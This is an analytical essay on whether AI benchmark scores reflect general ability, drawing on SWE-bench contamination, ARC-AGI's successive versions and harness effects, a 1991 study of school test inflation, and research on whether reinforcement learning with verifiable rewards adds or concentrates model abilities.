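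Faulty tests are a separate problem. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't mention. One task asked for type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation," so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One bug report described a single problem with a SymPy function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three problems.

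The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3, and it comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass those 82 without inside information, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Memorization also helps more when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can use the function name the tests expect. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore mainly reflect more memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

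OpenAI instead recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, with the same kinds of faults and some tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. A benchmark can evidently avoid most of the contamination and still be a poor measure.

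### What the differences between scores suggest

Suppose two models take a public test, a set of fresh items in the same format, and a test of the same skill in a new format. The scores are invented:

| | Public test | Fresh items, same format | New format, same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 | 58 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| A's lead | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Model A loses 6 points on fresh items and Model B loses none, which suggests that A remembered some of the public test. In the new format, A loses another 16 points and B loses 8. If the new format is 8 points harder for everyone, the other 8 points A lost had come from familiarity with the old format. On this reading, A's 20-point lead on the public test consists of 6 points from memory, 8 from practice with the format and 6 from greater skill.

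Attributing a lower score on fresh items to memory assumes that they are as hard as the public ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the fresh tasks that Chen and colleagues used. The fresh tasks may have been harder, so we can't attribute the difference of almost 30 points to memory. Comparing two models helps, since harder items should lower both models' scores. Successive versions of a benchmark often raise the same problem of unequal difficulty.

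It also assumes the samples are large enough. With 500 public items and 100 fresh ones, A's drop of 6 points would be about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. With 500 fresh items, the same drop would be about 2.3 standard errors.

Another assumption is that remembering leaked items doesn't help with fresh ones, but in the MuSR experiment, contamination added about 20 points to both. Comparing the two scores would therefore have shown no drop. So some of what looks like format practice in A could come from leaked questions, and B's steady score doesn't prove that B is uncontaminated.

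Finally, the new format has to require the same skill and be equally unfamiliar to both models. If B had also practiced the old format a little, some of its 8-point drop would come from losing a familiar format, and we would underestimate how much practice helped A. If the new format also tested something else, such as reading long documents, A might simply be worse at that.

### Giving every model the same practice

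Researchers can let every model practice the old format instead of looking for one that nobody has practiced. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did this with 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They call the underlying problem "training on the test task" and distinguish it from contamination. They don't consider it malpractice and compare it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

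They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' reports from around that time begin to mention material that resembles test questions. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

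Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested it again. The material for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantages on both benchmarks became small and statistically insignificant.

The researchers also reproduced the gap using only older models. They trained one group on similar tasks but not the other, and the trained group pulled ahead by about as much as the newer models had. When they then trained both groups this way, the gap disappeared again.

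Their best evidence against memorization comes from changing the format while keeping the questions. The usual versions of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, don't list the possible answers in the prompt. The researchers check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Memorizing the questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

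The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as how to take that test. The newer models could really have been better at mathematics, and the older models could then have learned the same skill through practice, so equal scores afterward don't show that the skill was superficial.

Practice moved the average model by 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one model by 21. In the MMLU rankings, the average move was 4.8 places. After the adjustment, newer models' improvement for a given amount of computing power was only about a sixth as large as it had seemed.

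The same remedy could help with models A and B. If A's lead on fresh items shrank from 14 points to about 6 after both had practiced, format familiarity would be a good explanation for the other 8. But researchers need access to the models' weights to train them, and the makers of closed models rarely allow enough access for this. Researchers also need enough practice material. Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, but someone would have to build thousands of realistic software tasks, and a developer's own collection might still be larger.

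The remedy indicates which model is better after equal preparation. That is useful for comparing training methods, but a customer who wants to use a model as it is would learn more from a test that resembles their own work.

### When a school district changed its test

Schools faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States that published every school's test results. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) described the study as one of the first of its kind. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

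The scores are grade equivalents, in which 0.1 is one month of the school year and 3.7 was the national median for third graders at the time of testing. For the median school, the mathematics scores were:

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.8 |

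Scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, and had recovered by 1990. Yet pupils in 1990 did about four months worse on Test C than pupils had done in 1986. Preparation for Test C had probably inflated the 1986 score too, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the 1990 pupils had learned less mathematics. When the researchers used norms from about the same time for both tests, the median school was six months lower on Test C than on Test B. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower, and one was more than three years lower.

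Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count, or teachers might have leaked the questions on the official one. The researchers checked by giving some pupils another version of Test B, with new questions in the same format. In mathematics, their median score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official test. Low effort or leaked questions should have produced a bigger drop. However, only about 136 pupils took both versions, and recently taking the official test may have helped them on the new one.

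Other pupils took a test that the researchers had written to cover the same content as Test B in a different format, with some open-ended questions. The researchers had allowed for its greater difficulty by comparing it with Test B in two other districts. In mathematics, the pupils scored seven months, or 15 percentile points, lower than on the official test. Scores held up on new questions but fell in a new format, which suggests teaching to the test rather than contamination.

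The results for reading were less consistent. Pupils scored three months lower on the researchers' own test, but the median pupil who took both commercial tests did equally well on each. Preparing for a particular test apparently distorted the comparison much less in reading than in mathematics.

Critics have questioned how much this study can support. *Source of Lake Wobegon* points out that neither the district nor the tests are identified. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and the district might not have taken part without it, but the anonymity makes the findings hard for others to check. Nonpartisan Education Review objects that the stakes were not high by the standards of 1990, when most states had tests that pupils needed to pass to graduate or move up a grade. In an interview with Tes, a British education magazine, Koretz replied in effect that a school can create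 enough pressure without formal penalties, just by regularly stressing how much the scores matter. If that is right, a benchmark score can influence what AI developers train on even if it isn't an official target.

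## Do high scores survive new tests and open problems?

The pupils' scores fell when their district changed its test and climbed back over the next few years. Leading AI models have twice followed a similar pattern on ARC-AGI, a puzzle series from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded. Each time the foundation released a new version, the models scored close to zero and later recovered.

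Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is different for every puzzle, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help. The foundation also keeps some puzzles private and bases official scores on those.

### o3 and the first puzzles

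On ARC-AGI, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. People at OpenAI said that these were a tiny fraction of its training data and that they had done no work aimed at ARC. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version trained without the puzzles, so it couldn't tell how much they had helped.

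The version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later had no direct training on the puzzles. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). These scores are 23 to 35 points below the earlier version's, but the gap is an unreliable measure of how much practice helped. Practice may have helped much less than that, because the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and images, and used less computing power. The released model had also probably come across the puzzles on the web, in which case the gap leaves out some of the benefit of practice.

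Even if o3 had not practiced, a score of 75.7% would not have been proof that it could adapt to anything new, because systems with almost no general ability have also done well on ARC puzzles. When o3 got that score, a large collection of programs from ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, could together reach 81% on private puzzles. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau got 45%, about the same as the released o3, with a network of only 7 million parameters.

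The preview scored 82.8% on public puzzles and 75.7% on private ones. Familiarity with the public puzzles could explain the gap, but with 400 public and 100 private puzzles, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. People need about 300 seconds for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the earlier ones. The released version of o3 scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

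The format was the same, so an unfamiliar format can't explain this drop. The new puzzles often combine several rules. With 20 basic operations to choose from, there are 400 possible two-step sequences and 160,000 four-step ones. A model that can find a two-step rule by trying likely candidates may be unable to find a four-step one.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compares seven systems that took both versions. All of them did worse on the second, losing 23–77% of their earlier score. Single general-purpose models lost 40–63%, and contest-winning systems built specifically for these puzzles lost 70–77%. We would expect roughly this pattern if specialized systems were narrower. But the contest entries also had to run on very small budgets, which would hurt them more on puzzles that need a lot of searching.

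By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. Contest entries also recovered. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best private score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2025 winner used a small model and many artificially generated practice puzzles. So a high score on ARC-AGI-2 can come from either a very capable general model or a specialist, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

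### The color code

In tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found a sign that general models had also become familiar with the format. The model receives each grid as an array of numbers, and the puzzles have a standard code that assigns a color to each number. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors, but Gemini's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)," which both match the code. Even assigning the code's ten colors to the numbers at random would get these two right only about once in 90 tries.

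So Gemini had almost certainly learned about ARC puzzles during training. It could have done so from the public puzzles, which had been on the web for six years, without seeing any private ones. Knowing which color each number stood for wouldn't help much by itself, since most rules would work just as well if 3 meant blue. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that models were overfitting to the format "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell," but didn't know how much this raised their scores.

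The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could do it on purpose, with the kind of synthetic data that Karpathy mentioned. The developer could generate millions of ARC-style puzzles, enough that nearly any private puzzle would resemble one the model had practiced. Keeping the test private wouldn't prevent this. However, a few words from one model don't show that Google did anything like it.

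### A new format

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. People can learn to play every game, but the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

That number is harder to interpret than a percentage of puzzles solved. On each level, a model's score is the square of the ratio between the number of actions a typical successful person needs and the number the model needs:

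level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first at human speed earns one fifteenth of the points, or 6.7%, and finishing it with four times as many actions earns 0.4%. A model that scores 0.5% may therefore be failing nearly everything, or it may be finishing all the introductory levels but taking far more actions than the person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

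In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by two other models. The models sometimes gave up a correct guess about a game or kept returning to a wrong one. A common failure was understanding what an action did but not how the game worked. These failures look like weaknesses in learning a new game, not just trouble reading the grid.

The new version changed the format, the skills required and the scoring at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop, which also had a fourth cause.

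### When the harness is to blame

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness turned out to discard the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had a record of its moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record grew too long, it lost the oldest moves too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score on the same public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it.

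This kind of drop is not good evidence that a model's skills are narrow, since a person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly. Arguably, though, it is a little narrow for a model to depend on the memory system it was trained with.

ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because it gives every developer the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should manage with one by choosing what to write down. Chollet nevertheless accepted OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer.

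ARC Prize now reports results both in its standard harness and with OpenAI's own memory features. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the memory features, or 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. But the harness can't explain all of the improvement, since OpenAI's best official score had been 7.8% two months earlier.

### Practice or general progress?

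Developers had time to prepare their models for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The article describes targeted reinforcement learning as a plausible reason for the gain but has no direct evidence of it. ARC Prize had offered preview games in 2025, yet the models released the following spring still scored below 1%. If practice explains the gain, it probably involved more than encountering a few games on the web.

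Models may also have seen the 25 public games in training. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), researchers hid the games' names from coding agents but acknowledged that a model might recognize a game by how it looks and behaves. They therefore claim their near-perfect results only for the public games.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score is better evidence because it comes from 55 games that ARC Prize keeps mostly secret. These games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Astra also invented a shorthand for keeping track of each game's objects and rules. Testing a commercial model carries a small risk of leaks because ARC Prize has to send it the games over the internet.

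*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested models on new games that nobody could have leaked. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used ARC Prize's game engine to write 28 games designed to differ from the public ones. Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played, but the same model had written the games, and several were versions of well-known puzzles. Another model, Kimi, solved 28% of the levels in the public games and 28% in the new games that the researchers kept, but they chose which games to keep partly to make these figures match.

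Leaked games are therefore unlikely to explain most of the recovery, but practice with similar games might. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting," and it has worked for specialized systems. The company Tufa Labs, for example, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Even if OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Astra would still have had to learn how to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal to do well on the private ones. That skill is broader than solving one puzzle, though it may not be useful outside small games with fixed rules.

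I'd guess that both practice and general progress contributed. OpenAI could find out by leaving games like these out of a model's training.

### Whose scores fall most

If some developers tune their models to benchmarks more than others do, their scores should fall further on a new version. The scoreboard on ARC Prize's *Results* page makes it possible to check this for the first two versions. Between July and September 2026, five developers released models that all scored between 90% and 92% on ARC-AGI-1:

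| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 91.2% | 60.4% | 30.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | 91.0% | 65.8% | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 90.7% | 59.6% | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 90.5% | 61.3% | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 90.2% | 61.4% | 28.8 |

The losses are very similar across the five developers. The two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, did no worse than the three American ones, which counts against the idea that developers of open models depend more on tuning for headline scores. The simplest explanation is that ARC-AGI-2 is harder for everyone by about the same amount. But we can't tell from these losses whether all five developers practiced heavily with colored grids, because that practice would help on both versions and leave the table much the same.

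Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an exception. It tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, against DeepSeek's 72.9%. If the test used 120 puzzles, as ARC Prize did in 2025, that difference is about two standard errors. I also picked this case as the most striking among more than 30 models, so some of the difference may be luck.

The differences are much larger on ARC-AGI-3:

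| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The games seem to require some minimum level of ability that smaller models lack, whoever makes them. The first two rows alone might suggest that Thinking Machines had trained its model for the old puzzles and Anthropic hadn't, but Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 5.5, collapsed too. ARC Prize noticed that the strongest models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. A modest improvement in understanding could therefore raise the score enormously.

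The harness also affects these comparisons, and the scoreboard doesn't list which one each model used. With provider-specific memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. In the standard harness, Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, and a leading 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. A customer choosing between Google and Anthropic could reach quite different conclusions from the two sets of results.

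Comparing a model's scores on public and private games is also a weak test for tuning, because ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones in the official harness, but that gap may reflect the difference in difficulty.

### From answers to proofs

GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck on the second level of a children's puzzle game. OpenAI was especially surprised by its low score because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, it has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

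Models were already doing well in math contests that count only the final answer, but they received very low marks when judges graded their written proofs on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The change of format matters because a program that checks only the final answer gives full credit for a lucky guess or an argument with a gap. A model trained on such rewards may never have needed to write a complete argument.

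The gap closed quickly. Later in 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs, after narrowly missing it in 2024. ARC Prize attributes this progress to reasoning models, but outsiders don't know how many proofs those models attempted in training. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated.

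All of these problems had known solutions, however, and a critic could still suspect that the models had seen something very similar.

### Problems nobody had solved

The solution to an open problem can't be in a model's training data if nobody has found it yet. In 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

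A model can still draw on published work that gets close to a solution, as any mathematician would. A less famous problem may also have a solution in a forgotten paper. It is hard to believe that such a solution exists for the Riemann hypothesis, given how many people have searched for a proof.

These results also make it hard to argue that models are narrow within mathematics. Sutskever's first student memorizes the techniques of competitive programming and then has a disappointing career, but models that had practiced contest problems went on to do mathematical research at the highest level. Tricks that work only on contest problems would not have helped much with the Riemann hypothesis, which doesn't fit the format of any benchmark.

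One reasonable reply from a critic is that developers may have trained their models directly on research mathematics, so the training tasks could have been very similar to the problems the models were later tested on. This is possible even for open problems, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a grader doesn't need to know the solution in advance. But finding proofs is a very broad skill, and a model that has it is not narrow in the way that a model good only at olympiad geometry would be.

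The other reply is that Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, and that we can infer little about Claude's success rate from one famous success. A model that solves one great problem and fails at a hundred easier ones is very useful to mathematics, but its ability may still be very jagged.

None of this shows how well models do at work that is hard to grade. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalized them. Formalizing a problem means stating exactly what would count as a solution, which is a large part of the difficulty in many other jobs. ARC Prize similarly notes that its own games have fixed mechanics and goals. The next version of its benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas. That would be closer to Sanderson's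 example of proposing good conjectures, a skill he doubted would ever have a benchmark.

Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos fits this pattern, although it doesn't establish the cause. Models may be unable to practice editing because nobody can grade it reliably. A proof can be checked step by step, but Patel may not know what he wants from a video until he has watched a version he doesn't like. It's also possible that models just aren't good enough with video.

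## Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards add ability or concentrate it?

A model can become narrower within mathematics while its mathematics scores rise. Suppose that before training it occasionally solves each of many problems, and afterward it solves some of them nearly every time and the others never. Its average score has gone up, but it can solve fewer problems than before.

Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds new abilities to a model or concentrates those it already has. The answer affects how much developers can gain by adding environments. If RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, training in more environments won't teach it skills it didn't learn in pretraining.

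### Counting more than one attempt

The usual way to study this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate. Researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k for any k up to n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Treating the success rate as exactly 20% would give 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

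Now suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

A chatbot user usually wants one good answer, so the trained model is much better for them. A mathematician who can generate 100 proofs and use a program to discard the 99 that fail would prefer the base model. Most published scores are based on one attempt, so they would show only the improvement from training.

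### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross like this in three fields:

| Field | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 with 8 billion | Six sets, from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME competition |
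| Programming | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
| Visual mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion | MathVista and MathVision |

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two models trained specifically for competition mathematics started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

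In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling. They also tried six training algorithms, which gave similar results. Even the best trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training left much of the base model's existing ability unused.

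Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@k can detect new ability.

The result is unsurprising, since the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of the groups for that problem contain a success, so nearly all of the learning comes from problems the model can already solve fairly often.

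Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t given what came before))

T is the number of tokens. The trained model's answers had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. But this comparison used only two competition problems, and a rare insight can easily have little effect on perplexity. If one token in a 1,000-token answer had a one-in-a-million chance, it would raise the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4% compared with a token the model was certain to write. The pass@k results are better evidence because they show how often the base model reaches a correct answer.

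### When a correct answer is a lucky guess

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing could also favor the base model over the trained one, because the base model's wrong answers vary more, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer can't land on the right one by luck.

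Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions. In GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. So the base models were often able to solve the hard problems by sound reasoning, though the AIME sample is tiny. The same crossing appeared in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests.

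Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were sound, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, one of the models that Yue and colleagues had tested stayed ahead of its base model on AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The result isn't conclusive, because an AI judge may be biased toward the trained model's tidier explanations, but it suggests that lucky guesses caused a good part of the crossing on AIME.

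### Does longer training help?

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that it could. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep training going that long, they penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically replaced the copy.

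On some tasks the trained model did better at every number of attempts, including tasks that the base model never solved. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the trained model again solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts. Both findings can be right, since RL may add the most ability in areas that pretraining barely covered and mostly concentrate existing ability in mathematics, which pretraining covered well.

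The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) still lists whether longer RL expands a model's abilities as an open question, and notes that its experiments did not test ProRL.

Another approach is to train on tasks in a planned order, called a curriculum, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does in answer to Yue and colleagues. This should help because practice on moderately hard problems might raise the success rate on a very hard one from 0.1% to 5%. About a third of the groups for that problem would then contain a success, up from fewer than one in a hundred, and the model could start learning from it.

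### Choosing, combining and discovering

It is hard to tell whether an ability is new when nobody knows exactly what was in a model's pretraining data. In several studies from 2026, researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on material they control.

In one such setup, *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that RL mostly selects among strategies from the pretraining data, and that better execution of a strategy is sometimes a secondary cause of the gains. The trained models learned to use different strategies for different problems rather than settling on one.

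This kind of concentration doesn't have to make a model narrower. Suppose a model knows two methods, each of which works on a different half of the problems, and picks one at random. It solves every problem 50% of the time. If RL teaches it which method suits which problem, it can solve all of them every time without learning a new method, and its pass@k doesn't fall on any problem. In the example with the 90% and the 0%, by contrast, the model applied what worked on the first problem to the second.

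*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies when a model learns to switch like this. In its game, an agent can use a familiar key or switch to a hammer, and the key usually works. Before RL, the models chose each tool in roughly the proportions they had seen in their training text. RL moved them toward whichever tool was better in each situation, as long as switching had appeared often enough in that text. This happened even though the agent had used the key in most of the rewarded games.

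When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions in the text, the model learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups, and RL closed 83% of the gap to perfect play. When the switch was rarer, RL strengthened the preference for the key. So the same training method can make a model more or less flexible, depending on the text it was trained on beforehand.

The title is a little too strong, though. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during RL, but its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The agent had evidently learned something broader than a list of moves that had worked.

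In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Saxe (2026) go further and conclude that RL can combine basic skills into higher-level strategies. They used a rewrite grammar, a set of rules for replacing some symbols with others. A single replacement is a basic skill, and solving a whole puzzle takes a sequence of them. If the same holds for large models, calling the result "concentration" would be misleading, because learning to combine known skills adds a new ability.

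The distinction also becomes blurry in long tasks. In the earlier example of a job with 20 steps, a base model that takes the right step half the time would finish about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1000 is only about 0.1%. If RL raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it would finish 36% of the time. At each step, RL has only made the model more likely to do something it already did half the time, but the base model was unusable for the whole job.

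Mehta and colleagues found something like this in programming. Their base model's median failed attempt at a task from the DeepSWE benchmark still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After comparing attempts from before and after training, they concluded that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge and that training taught it to finish tasks, for example by implementing every requirement and checking that older functions still worked.

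Their scores also show why a single attempt per task can't settle the question. The base model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 and the trained model solved five, which could mean that training added ability. But a model with a 1% chance of solving each task would also score zero about half the time, so the base model might have solved some too with more attempts.

Most of the evidence for concentration comes from fairly small models that answered a question in one go. A base model seems unlikely to have found the recent mathematical discoveries in a few hundred tries, because a long proof requires many correct steps in a row, and a model that often went wrong would almost never complete one. However, outsiders can't test this, because the companies don't release the base models.

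### Why answers lose variety

A trained model often gives the same kind of answer again and again. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

With two possible tokens, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits if one has a 99% chance.

Suppose two methods both solve a problem, and the model uses the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 2%. In a group of eight attempts, the first method is missing about 17% of the time and the second about 85% of the time. So most updates make the first method more likely and give the second no credit. Since probabilities must sum to one, the second method tends to become less likely even though it works just as well. The AI safety group Geodesic calls this type of dynamic "rich-get-richer" in *Toy models of initialisation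 effects on RL dynamics*.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the cost in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Across many models, the following curve fit the relation between the test score R and the entropy well:

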